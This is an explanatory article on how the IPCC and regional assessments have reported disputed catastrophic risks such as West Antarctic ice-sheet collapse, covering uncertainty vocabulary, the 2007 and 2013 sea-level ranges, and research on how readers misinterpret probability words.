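# How scientific assessments report catastrophic risks that experts dispute: climate change and AI

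## What is a disputed catastrophic risk, and how can an assessment report one?

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that a panel of experts writes for decision-makers. Governments use assessments for subjects with more research than any ministry could read, such as climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists agree on much of what these panels report, but disputed catastrophic risks are harder to handle. A disputed catastrophic risk is an outcome that may never happen but would do enormous and perhaps irreversible harm, and competent researchers looking at the same evidence give it very different odds. Examples include the collapse of a polar ice sheet and the loss of human control over AI systems.

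A panel that reviews research cannot run the experiment that would settle such a dispute, so it has to decide what to report in the meantime. Climate scientists have faced that decision since 1990, and most of the vocabulary for reporting these disputes comes from them.

### How the IPCC makes a report

Later assessment bodies have had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model to draw on. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it had 195 member governments in January 2024. It does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to read the published literature and judge what it supports. The IPCC (2024) describes their assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Authors may describe the probable effects of a course of action, but they do not tell governments which course to take.

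The IPCC works in cycles of five to seven years. In each cycle, three working groups write one report each, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways of limiting climate change), and a synthesis report combines them. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the steps. Experts draft an outline, which member governments agree. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership, the Bureau, selects from the nominees. Outside experts review the first draft, then experts and governments review the second, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short front part of the report. Authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the replies. Under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, lead authors should also clearly identify differing views that have significant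 scientific or technical support, which bears directly on disputed risks.

In the last stage, government delegates negotiate the Summary for Policymakers line by line until they agree on the wording, with the authors present to keep every change consistent with the underlying chapters. In the IPCC's (2024) terms, governments "approve" the summary but only "accept" the full report, which means they endorse it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating its sentences. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of this final stage, calls these summaries the IPCC's most circulated products and traces their sentences and figures into ministers' speeches and press coverage. A warning that appears only in a chapter therefore has a much smaller audience.

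The procedure depends on governments agreeing, and they have not yet agreed on when the reports of the seventh cycle, which began in July 2023, should appear. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time running to settle the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some governments want all three reports in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's formal review of collective progress. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come out afterwards. At a resumed session in December, governments passed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026) lists the four timetables considered in October,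 all of which place the next physical-science report in April or May 2028. Until then, the 2021 report remains the IPCC's latest full account of the physical science.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

Researchers have projected future sea level since the 1970s, and much of their disagreement throughout has been about how the polar ice sheets will behave. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, single out West Antarctica. Most of the ice sheet there rests on ground below sea level. Floating ice shelves around its edge hold back the ice behind them, and warmer air and warmer water can both weaken the shelves. John Mercer warned of a "threat of disaster" from the region in 1978, and added that nobody then could know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

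Two mechanisms could speed the loss. Marine ice sheet instability is a self-reinforcing retreat of ice whose bed lies below sea level and slopes down inland. As the edge of the grounded ice retreats, it reaches deeper ground, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out to sea faster, so the edge retreats further. Marine ice cliff instability is more contested. If the floating ice shelves broke up, they would leave tall ice cliffs at the water's edge. Cliffs above a certain height might collapse under their own weight and expose further cliffs, which would collapse in turn. Experts who take this mechanism seriously project far higher sea levels than those who doubt it.

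### The same median and a different tail

A tail risk is an outcome at the far end of the range of possibilities, usually severe and thought improbable. Two experts can disagree about a tail risk even when they agree about nearly everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coastal city asks two glaciologists how far the sea will rise by 2100. Both believe the rise will exceed 1.5 metres if the ice sheet collapses quickly, but they disagree about how likely a quick collapse is.

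| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Median (even chance of more or less) | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Range holding the middle two-thirds of the probability | 40 to 60 cm | 40 to 63 cm |
| Chance of more than 1.5 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

The first two rows would look like consensus in any published table, but the estimates in the third differ by a factor of a hundred, and the city's decision depends on them. Suppose a higher flood barrier costs 100 million dollars and would prevent 10 billion dollars of damage if the sea rose by more than 1.5 metres. On A's figures, the expected damage without the barrier is 10 million dollars, a tenth of what the barrier costs. On B's, it is 1 billion dollars, ten times the cost. Averaging the two estimates doesn't solve the problem. The barrier is worth building if B's view gets more than one-eleventh of the weight, but choosing the weight means judging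 which expert is right about the ice, which the city could not do.

The economist Frank Knight separated measurable uncertainty, which he called risk, from the unmeasurable kind. Daniel Ellsberg later used the word ambiguity for a quality that grows as "the amount, type, reliability, and unanimity of information" declines. Kopp and colleagues use it for the part of uncertainty that no single probability distribution can express, which arises when several distributions are reasonable and analysts cannot agree how to weight them. Expert A's range of 40 to 60 centimetres is quantifiable uncertainty, while the gap between A's curve and B's is ambiguity. An assessment can show that ambiguity as a probability box, a band that encloses all the rival curves.

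Deep uncertainty is closely related to ambiguity. Robert Lempert, a policy analyst, and colleagues define it as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value to set on the outcomes. The first two conditions produce ambiguity. The third concerns what people care about, so more research on glaciers would not settle it. Kopp and colleagues also note that deep uncertainty tends to be a yes-or-no category, while ambiguity comes in degrees. For example, sea-level projections for the next few decades contain fairly little ambiguity, and projections for the end of the century under high emissions contain a lot.

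### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has two scales for saying how sure its authors are. The 2000 guidance for its third assessment combined them, so that "medium confidence", for instance, meant a probability of 33 to 67 per cent. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separated them, and the sixth assessment still used that version.

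Likelihood is a probability range attached to a word.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

The bands overlap because "likely" sets a minimum probability but no maximum. A "likely range" is an interval that assessors judge to have at least about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, which leaves up to about a one-third chance that the value lies outside it. Expert B's one-in-ten chance of catastrophe fits within that remainder, so a likely range can be correct without indicating that a collapse is possible.

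Confidence is a judgement of how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and expert agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that these levels are not probabilities.

Because one scale describes the outcome and the other describes the state of knowledge about it, a finding can be high on one and low on the other. Three fair dice are exceptionally unlikely to all come up six (the chance is 1 in 216), and this can be stated with very high confidence. If a single new model that nobody else has checked gives a 95 per cent chance that a certain glacier will retreat past a certain ridge by 2060, the figure falls in the "very likely" band, but confidence in it ought to be low. The scales also differ in what they imply about the opposite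 finding. If an outcome is likely, its opposite is unlikely by definition, but low confidence in a finding gives no reason for high confidence in its opposite. The IPCC's 2021 report adds that low confidence does not imply distrust, because a low-confidence statement is the best conclusion that current knowledge allows.

These rules are hard to apply to disputed catastrophes. Authors are normally supposed to attach a likelihood only where their confidence is high or very high, and for the collapse of an ice sheet there is little evidence and little agreement. Yet Mastrandrea and colleagues also urge authors to report on the tails of distributions, because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible. They therefore advise authors to present low-confidence findings only for "areas of major concern" and to explain why they present them. They also recommend considering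 formal elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts. Each author team still has to decide much for itself, and in 2021 the IPCC acknowledged that its framework for communicating uncertainty does not cover deep uncertainty.

Readers can also misinterpret the likelihood words in an assessment, even when they have the key that defines them. The IPCC's 2021 report cites a survey by Budescu and colleagues, with 10,792 responses from 24 countries, in which lay people were given the IPCC's key. They still took high-likelihood statements to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and low-likelihood statements to mean something more probable.

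### Four ways to report it

An author team with both A and B in its literature can do one of four things about the collapse.

An assessment can leave a disputed ice-sheet collapse out of its table and give numbers only for processes that scientists understand well. Every figure then has solid evidence behind it, which leaves critics little to dispute. But readers may mistake the top of the range for the most that could happen. The IPCC's first three assessments kept rapid ice-sheet loss out of their sea-level tables, although their authors discussed it and judged a large Antarctic contribution within a century improbable.

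Mentioning the collapse in words takes almost no extra work. The table stays as it was, and a sentence near it warns that the rise could be larger. But the table can be reused without the sentence. Kopp and colleagues observe that figures and tables get more attention than text, both while a report is in preparation and after it appears. National and local bodies then reduce the projections to the one or two values that an engineer can use, and a caveat without a number has no obvious place in a building code.

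A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an outcome could come about, given without a probability. In this case it might run from the early break-up of the ice shelves to failing cliffs and on to a particular sea level at a particular date. A planner can test a barrier against that storyline without first deciding which experts are right, but cannot weigh the cost of the barrier against the odds of needing it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history of the panel's methods, adds that it is often hard to tell whether such narratives are internally consistent, or whether a set of them covers the full range of what could happen. Since 2021 the IPCC has applied storylines to what it calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which include those whose probability is low and those whose probability is not well known. The label is misleading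 for the second group, since a reader who sees only the name will assume that somebody has worked out the odds and found them small.

The remaining option is to publish numbers and mark them as low confidence, as the IPCC did for sea level in 2021. This gives planners figures to use in their calculations and shows how large the disagreement is. But people can quote a number without its label as easily as they can quote a table without its caveat, and they may end up treating the upper end of one disputed model's range as a forecast. If the mechanism behind that number later turns out to be wrong, the panel itself will have raised a false alarm.

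Panels therefore have to choose whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed warning, and the IPCC's 2021 report accepts that social values can influence that choice. It also describes a second trade-off, between a wide range that is more likely to contain the truth and a narrow one that tells the reader more. An author team that widens its range to include Expert B's view is more likely to be right, but research cited by the IPCC finds that lay readers tend to take a wide range as a sign that the scientists do not know.

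## Why did early climate assessments leave ice-sheet collapse out of their numbers?

John Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University, first linked a warming atmosphere to a rapid break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet in a 1968 conference paper, which attracted very little attention. He tried again in *Nature* in 1978, warning of a "threat of disaster". As evidence, he cited a warm period 125,000 years ago, when the sea stood about six metres higher than now, and lake sediments suggesting that the ice sheet had disappeared at some point in the past million years or so. In a passage quoted by the blog Climate Code Red (2017), Mercer wrote that a rapid loss of the ice might be under way within about 50 years, and that most of the ice sheet could then disappear within a century.

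Many of Mercer's colleagues thought his warning about ice-sheet collapse was alarmist. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist at NASA, recalled that people gave more authority to the scientists who disputed Mercer, and he suspected that funding agencies also favored caution. He described this as his impression and added that it was not obvious at the time who was right.

### The argument before the IPCC

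Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019) reconstruct the dispute in *Discerning Experts*, a history of environmental assessments that draws on archives and interviews with participants. Mercer's paper led to a conference at Orono, Maine, in 1980, where glaciologists disagreed openly about how stable the ice was. Charles Bentley, the senior figure in West Antarctic fieldwork, and Terry Hughes of the University of Maine held the most opposed views. By 1982 Hughes thought the ice sheet could collapse in about 200 years, while Bentley thought it would take at least 500.

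Estimates of sea-level rise by 2100 also varied widely. In a 1983 report for the US National Academy of Sciences, the oceanographer Roger Revelle projected a rise of about 70 centimetres and warned that the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet could add much more. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency published a range of 144 to 217 centimetres. The agency could not calculate how fast the ice would melt, so it assumed that ice would contribute either as much as the thermal expansion of seawater or twice as much. The Reagan administration used the gap between the two reports to dismiss the higher estimate as alarmist.

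Nearly all the specialists could accept that sustained warming would destroy the ice sheet over many centuries, but they disagreed about whether it could happen sooner. A panel looking for a statement that everyone would sign therefore settled on the slow collapse. Oppenheimer and colleagues argue that this is how the reassuring view came to prevail. The same approach would have produced an alarming statement if the specialists had all agreed on a fast collapse and disagreed only about an even faster one.

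### "Unlikely", "low", "very unlikely"

The collapse stayed out of the IPCC's tables in 1990, 1995 and 2001, but each report gave its chance in words.

| Report | Chance of a major loss from West Antarctica within about a century | What the authors added |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "unlikely" | Antarctica as a whole should gain ice, because warmer air brings more snow |
| 1995 | "low" | Too little is known about what would trigger a collapse to quantify the risk |
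| 2001 | "very unlikely" | The projected range makes no allowance for instability, and over 1,000 years the ice sheet could add up to 3 metres |

Kopp and colleagues observe that the early assessments treated a collapse as improbable when they could have treated it as ambiguous. The two ideas appear side by side in the 1995 chapter, which said that ignorance limited the ability to quantify the risk and, in the next sentence, judged the likelihood low. It did so mainly because there was no sign of trouble. The few measurements then available were consistent with an ice sheet in balance or growing slightly.

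The phrase "very unlikely", used in 2001, was also weaker than it sounds. On the IPCC's scale it allowed a chance of up to one in ten, which would have been high enough for Expert B's city to build its flood barrier.

Who wrote the chapters also mattered. Johannes Oerlemans, a Dutch glaciologist who jointly led the 1990 sea-level chapter, told the historians that he and his colleagues simply invited a few people to a workshop. A prominent American glaciologist declined, then read the draft and sent scathing comments, including that it should cover West Antarctica in far more detail. "I'm sure we wrote something," Oerlemans recalled. He had also helped develop the computer model that specialists regarded as the best available until the early 2000s, and it supported the view that the ice sheet was stable.

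### Observations that the models could not reproduce

In the mid-1990s, as Steig and Neff (2018) recount in *The prescience of paleoclimatology and the future of the Antarctic ice sheet*, researchers discovered rapid melting beneath the floating shelf of Pine Island Glacier, one of the main outlets for West Antarctic ice. Soon afterwards they found that this glacier and others nearby were thinning and retreating. Between 31 January and 5 March 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Twenty years earlier, Hughes had argued that losing an ice shelf would make the ice behind it surge, and Bentley had argued against this. Ice-sheet models in 2002 could reproduce neither the break-up nor the acceleration.

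Satellite measurements of changes in the Earth's gravity added evidence that Antarctica as a whole was losing ice, although three successive IPCC reports had expected it to gain ice. The 2007 chapter on snow and ice concluded that Greenland and Antarctica had very likely been raising sea level since 1993.

These findings discredited the models but did not show that a collapse was near. A decade of faster flow could have been the start of a long retreat or a temporary fluctuation, and glaciologists could not yet tell which from the measurements. They are now more certain about the distant future than about this century. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties* (2025), which combines two ice-sheet models calibrated against observations, finds that the West Antarctic ice sheet is virtually certain to be lost eventually if very strong warming comes early in the millennium. The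 2001 judgement covered only the years to 2100, so it may still prove correct.

Other ways of estimating the rise were available by then. One relied on past climates. In 2006 RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, pointed to estimates of about a metre per century, drawn partly from ancient warm periods and partly from comparison with West Antarctica's present discharge. Another, known as the semi-empirical method, measured how sea level had responded to temperature in the past and extended that relationship into the future, without modelling the physics of ice. It usually gave higher figures than the physical models did, but a relationship fitted to a period without a collapse contains no information about one. In 1982 Vivien Gornitz and colleagues had used such a relationship to calculate a rise of about 16 centimetres per degree of warming, and cautioned that West Antarctica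 might disintegrate in a way their formula could not capture. According to Oppenheimer and colleagues, the new semi-empirical projections also came out after the IPCC's deadline for literature.

### What the 2007 table contained

The Summary for Policymakers of the 2007 physical-science report projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century, across all its emissions scenarios. The column header called this a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". "Dynamical" refers to ice sliding into the sea rather than melting in place.

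The header was easy to misread because the projections excluded only part of the ice flow. They included flow from Greenland and Antarctica at the faster rates observed between 1993 and 2003. But they held those rates constant for the rest of the century, so they left out any further acceleration.

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) estimated that faster ice-sheet flow would add as much as 0.17 metres to sea-level rise under the highest emissions if the extra flow grew in proportion to global temperature. The underlying chapter labelled this figure illustrative and left it out of the totals. Including it would have raised the top of the range from 0.59 to about 0.76 metres. The text of the summary rounded the effect to between 0.1 and 0.2 metres and said that larger values were possible, but gave no likelihood, best estimate or upper bound because the process was too poorly understood.

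The IPCC was just as cautious about the sea-level range it printed in 2007. The range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results, and the IPCC did not say how likely sea level was to stay within it. In 2013 it returned to giving "likely" ranges and put ice-sheet collapse in a written caveat.

### How the authors reached that decision

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed participants and studied IPCC documents for *The rapid disintegration of projections*. They found that new observations were the main reason the earlier consensus broke down, but that the organisation of the work made the problem worse. The IPCC's leadership had decided against a single sea-level chapter, so separate teams wrote about snow and ice, the oceans, past climates and projections. The evidence that the ice was changing fast, and the evidence that it had collapsed before, were therefore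 in different chapters from the table of future sea levels.

Other teams working on the same report handled disagreement differently. The study's conclusions, which the climate scientist Curry (2012) reprinted with comments in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, give two examples. The physical scientists who assessed climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, showed the full spread of estimates with their probabilities. The working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in it. IPCC rules therefore did not forbid a wide range for West Antarctica.

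Petersen (2022), a Dutch government delegate, reprints in *Disciplines* his diary entry for 31 January 2007, during the session that approved the summary. He asked two IPCC authors how high the sea could rise by 2100. The models gave at most 59 centimetres, but accelerated melting might take the rise above a metre. The summary could mention the metre without a probability, or say only that the authors could not identify an upper limit. The authors proposed the second option, and every delegation accepted it. Petersen found the wording unsatisfactory but did not press the point, because he felt that the IPCC had a duty to say what it did not know.

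Petersen blames the IPCC's practice of ranking models of physical processes above reconstructions of the past. The historians agree, writing that the IPCC authors had no model they trusted and so in effect entered the extra ice loss as zero. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. Petersen had argued for a number, and Michael Oppenheimer, who co-wrote the article and the book, was an IPCC author who had already criticised the 2007 table in print. The diary has the advantage that Petersen wrote it at the time.

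### Was the refusal a failure or an act of courage?

In *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* that September, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed the IPCC to establish agreement on the basic science. They wrote that readers anchor on a published number and lose sight of the caveats. The table's range was narrower and its top figure lower than in 2001, which gave the impression that knowledge had improved when observations had just undermined the models. Oppenheimer and colleagues also pointed to alternatives the IPCC could have used, including expert elicitation for the long term.

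Assessments of the ozone layer had set a precedent. Until 1985, they relied on models that omitted certain chemical reactions because most researchers had discounted them. Those reactions turned out to cause the Antarctic ozone hole. When every model omits the same process, close agreement among the models does not show how much that process matters.

Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprinted long extracts from the article and took its central message to be that the scientific consensus probably underestimates future impacts. This is a stronger claim than that the IPCC should report more of the range. According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in *Science* the following January accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the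 IPCC to understate the risk.

The later interviews give the letter some support, because no participant mentioned pressure to agree. O'Reilly and her co-authors acknowledge that the team may have been right not to force a consensus where none existed. But the need for agreement could still shape the result without anyone applying pressure. If a number enters the table only when the experts broadly accept it, a dispute is enough to keep it out.

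According to Kopp and colleagues, some observers called it "courageous" to withhold likely ranges that users expected but the science could not support. Others objected that a range including only some ice-sheet processes would confuse people about what it represented. These judgements are compatible, since the first concerns the missing probabilities and the second concerns the printed range. Declining to state a likelihood was well justified, but leaving 0.59 metres as the highest total in the table was much less so, because the same chapter contained an illustrative addition to that total, which could have been shown in a second column without any new science.

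Curry, often a critic of the IPCC, thought the trouble began with overconfidence in the 2001 report. In her view, the 2007 report should have explained openly why scientists knew less than the 2001 report had claimed, and should have included every plausible scenario, even those based on rough calculations.

### What users did with the range

People soon quoted the 59-centimetre figure without its header. RealClimate's *How much will sea level rise?* (2008) complained that headlines gave it as the most the sea could rise by 2100. In It for the Gold's *4 meter sea level rise precedent* (2007) quotes a critique that the figure left out 20 centimetres or more for the ice sheets and roughly 15 for the warmest temperatures that the IPCC itself considered likely. Past sea level had also risen faster than the models could explain. The critic concluded that a rise of more than a metre was possible,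 but stressed that this was not a prediction.

The effect on planning was a more serious concern than the effect on headlines. Kopp and colleagues think the 2007 presentation may have led some users to plan on the partial range alone, but they do not count the cases, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Only countries with their own sea-level scientists could account for the missing ice themselves. The United Kingdom's 2009 assessment included an independently developed high-end scenario, which it compared with the IPCC's projections plus the scaled-up ice discharge. It did not present the scenario as a forecast. Planners could use it to prepare contingency measures and decide what to monitor, so that they would notice early if sea level began to follow the higher path. California's assessors later borrowed the scenario's label, H++, for an extreme scenario of their own.

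## Did warnings given only in words reach planners?

In its 2013 report, the IPCC put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 0.52 to 0.98 metres under the highest emissions scenario. It still could not calculate how fast Antarctic ice might collapse, so it described that possibility in words beside the numbers. The IPCC said that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on ground below sea level could lift the sea substantially above the likely range this century. It had medium confidence that the extra rise would not exceed "several tenths of a meter".

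This warning was more useful than the one in 2007 because it named the process and gave a rough size. Kopp and colleagues note that it appeared in the chapter text, the chapter's main table and the table of the Summary for Policymakers. But it gave no probability for a collapse; the "medium confidence" applied only to the ceiling on the extra rise. Planners also had to add the extra rise themselves. Someone who took "several tenths" to mean three to five tenths would get a high-end total of about 1.3 to 1.5 metres, while someone who copied only the figures would have a high-end total of only 0.98 metres.

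### What "likely" meant in 2013

The range was also easy to misread. The authors ran a large set of projections and took the middle 90 per cent of the results, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They published that interval as the likely range, with a probability of about 66 per cent.

The IPCC had a good reason for lowering the figure. Climate models share assumptions, so they can agree more closely than the evidence justifies. For the transient climate response (how much the planet warms while carbon dioxide is still rising), the middle 90 per cent of model results roughly matched the range that the IPCC considered likely after weighing several kinds of evidence. The IPCC therefore treated the models' 90 per cent range as a two-thirds range for its other long-term projections, including sea level. Readers of the summary could learn this from a footnote to the table.

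The sea-level chapter's authors also departed from the IPCC's scale, on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent. They used it to mean about 66 per cent, but said so only after the report was out. In October 2013 a news story in *Science* gave "a worst case of 1 meter by 2100". In December the same authors replied in a letter to the journal, *Sea-Level Rise by 2100* (Church et al., 2013), that there was "roughly a one-third probability" of a rise outside the likely range. They wrote that the top of the range "should not be misconstrued as a worst-case upper limit". They acknowledged that planners might need to adopt a particular number as a limit, but said they could not determine precisely which one from the science.

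If the projections followed a bell curve, which the IPCC did not claim, a 90 per cent probability for the range of 52 to 98 centimetres would mean a 1-in-20 chance of more than 98 centimetres. A 66 per cent probability would mean a chance of about 1 in 6, and the level with a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded would be about 115 centimetres. An engineer who wanted a 1-in-20 margin and mistook the 66 per cent range for a 90 per cent range would therefore build about 17 centimetres too low, before making any allowance for a collapse.

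A two-thirds range also does not show how the remaining third divides between higher and lower outcomes. Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson report in *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios* that in 2020 several past and present IPCC authors argued that outcomes above the projected range were far more probable than outcomes below it. They wanted the IPCC to change its terms to avoid accidentally hiding the worst cases. Other researchers had found the 2013 range reassuring. Clark et al. (2015) reviewed newer studies and concluded that unstable retreat might already have begun in parts of West Antarctica but would affect only a few ice streams this century. They thought an extra rise of several tens of centimetres had become less probable.

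### What national and regional assessors made of it

National and regional assessors turn the IPCC's global projections into figures for their own coasts, and planners usually work from those figures. Kopp and colleagues examined eight such assessments that used the IPCC's 2013 projections. They recorded how each team interpreted the likely range and whether it considered a collapse of marine-based Antarctic ice.

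| Assessment | IPCC author on the team | Probability given to the likely range | Antarctic collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2014 | No | 90% | High-end scenario, citing the IPCC's caveat |
| Connecticut, 2019 | No | 90% | Considered, from other sources |
| Louisiana, 2017 | No | 66–100% | Considered, from other sources |
| Netherlands, 2014 | Unclear | 90% | Considered, from other sources |
| North Carolina, 2015 | No | 90% | Not considered |
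| Norway, 2015 | Yes | 66–100% | High-end estimates, citing the caveat |
| Singapore, 2015 | Yes | 66–100% | High-end scenario, citing the caveat |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | Yes | 66% | Illustrated in an appendix, citing the caveat |

The main count by Kopp and colleagues covers five teams that had no IPCC author to guide them: the three from US states, one from Canada and one from the Netherlands. Four of the five gave the range a 90 per cent probability. Louisiana's team reasonably used the IPCC's published definition, but none of the five arrived at "about 66 per cent", which is what the sea-level authors meant. Four made some attempt to include a collapse, and only Canada's gave the IPCC's caveat as the reason.

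The paper's main text counts the Netherlands among the teams without an IPCC author, but its supplementary table lists the Dutch team as having one. If the table is right, the number of teams without an IPCC author falls to four, three of which read the range as 90 per cent. It would also mean that having an IPCC author on the team did not always prevent this mistake.

The three teams that certainly included an IPCC author all cited the caveat, and one of them, the British team, read the range as intended. The warning seems to have reached planners more reliably through IPCC authors on their teams than through the written report. But the sample is too small to show this firmly, and countries that supply IPCC authors probably have more sea-level expertise in general.

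Kopp and colleagues conclude that most of the experts on these teams knew that high-end sea-level rise mattered, though often not from the IPCC's sentence. Only North Carolina's team left out an Antarctic ice collapse altogether. The harm from the failed caveat therefore depended on whether a region had scientists who followed the Antarctic research themselves. Misreading the range was more serious, because local experts did not correct it.

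Kopp and several of his co-authors worked on the IPCC's 2021 report and cite these results as a reason for its redesign, so they have an interest in showing that the older method failed. But they published the entry for each assessment, which lets others check the count.

### What American states and cities tried

Between the 2013 and 2021 IPCC reports, several US assessment teams looked for better ways to present unlikely but extreme sea level rise. Many started from projections that Kopp and other researchers published in 2014, which gave fuller probabilities for extreme outcomes than the IPCC had and estimated them for individual places on the coast. The teams still had to decide how to handle processes that those probabilities did not cover well.

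California's 2017 assessment gave a median for sea-level rise, a likely range defined as exactly the 17th to 83rd percentiles, and the 95th and 99.5th percentiles. It also included a scenario called H++, with no probability attached. New York City's climate panel soon did much the same, with a scenario named "Antarctic Rapid Ice Melt". Both took their high-end scenarios from a federal estimate that global sea level could plausibly rise by at most 2.5 metres by 2100.

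California's method brought the extreme scenario for sea-level rise into planning guidance. The state's 2018 guidance reproduced the assessment's table and drew boxes around certain columns. It recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions with little aversion to risk, and H++, which includes a disputed ice-sheet collapse, for decisions where failure would be intolerable. Officials could then plan for that collapse without having to find it in a chapter of the assessment. Such numbers can change as the research changes, and federal agencies lowered their top scenario to 2.0 metres in 2022.

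Maryland's 2018 report put fairly conservative projections, up to the 99th percentile, in its main table. The text directly below gave a higher range from a model that allowed tall ice cliffs to collapse. An early draft had put both sets in tables, but the team moved the higher set into prose because some authors feared that readers would not see how much less confidence it deserved. The IPCC did something similar in 2013, but Maryland's text included actual figures, which planners could copy if they noticed them.

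New Jersey's 2019 panel, with Kopp as lead author, used probability boxes to combine the rival estimates. One set of projections was broadly in line with the IPCC's, and the other was based on the judgements of ice-sheet experts, who had considered more ways for ice to be lost. The panel reported bounds that held for both. The low end of its likely range had a "greater than 83 per cent" chance of being exceeded, and the high end had a "less than 17 per cent" chance. In practice, the IPCC-like projections set the low end and the experts' judgements set the high end.

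For the two invented glaciologists, a New Jersey-style table would give a likely range of 40 to 63 centimetres, since Expert A's middle two-thirds ran from 40 to 60 and Expert B's from 40 to 63. A reader would barely notice from that range that they disagreed. But B gives a one-in-ten chance to a rise of more than 1.5 metres, so the row for a "less than 5 per cent" chance would have to show a figure above 1.5 metres. The table therefore shows a disputed catastrophe only if it has rows for low enough probabilities. New Jersey's planning guidance includes such a row, since it recommends central, 17 per cent and 5 per cent values for different tolerances of risk.

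Kopp and colleagues describe these designs but don't compare the decisions that followed from them, and they say researchers still need to study whether one form of presentation leads to better planning than another. The California and New Jersey designs have the clearest advantage over the IPCC's caveat because they put the high end in the same table as the other projections. The IPCC drew on both designs for its 2021 report.

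### How readers take the IPCC's probability words

The people who misread the likely range were mostly specialists, but psychologists had already measured how the general public reads the IPCC's vocabulary. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60 per cent of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the 2007 report, with the probability words highlighted. They moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors meant, and also marked the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

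Sixty-five of the volunteers did this without help, 67 could open the IPCC's key at any time by clicking a button, and 91 saw a range of numbers printed beside each word. The table compares the last group with the other two combined.

| Word | IPCC definition | Median reading, words alone | Median reading, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% or more | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66% or more | 67% | 70% |
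| Unlikely | 33% or less | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less | 33% | 17% |

Printing the numbers on the screen cut the share of readings outside the IPCC's definition from 53 to 41 per cent, which is an improvement but still leaves many readings wrong. The key helped less. When volunteers marked the lowest and highest values for "very likely", only 6 per cent of those with the key kept both at 90 per cent or above, compared with 3 per cent of those without it.

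The bottom row, "very unlikely", matters most for catastrophes. The IPCC had used the phrase in 2001 for a major loss of West Antarctic ice during the 21st century, and one of the test sentences used it for an abrupt change in the ocean's overturning circulation. Half of the people who saw only words took it to mean a chance of one in three or more. Awkward wording may explain some of this, because the researchers had created several of the sentences by rewriting positive statements as negative ones, but they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

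Lay readers tend to interpret every probability as closer to 50 per cent than intended. The assessment teams that read the IPCC's likely range as a 90 per cent range made the opposite error, at least about the tail, because they thought a high rise was less probable than the IPCC did.

Readers also interpret the same words differently. Juanchich (2020) notes that in earlier research some people took "unlikely" to mean a 5 per cent chance and others 50 per cent. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that Americans' readings varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. Putting numbers beside the words helped people whatever their politics, which is useful for a contested subject because some readers don't already trust the scientists.

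The largest repeat, the 24-country survey that the IPCC cited in 2021, compared giving readers the key alone with printing numbers beside the words. It covered 25 samples in 17 languages, and *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the pull towards 50 per cent appeared in every sample. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent. Printing the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words and made interpretations more similar across languages.

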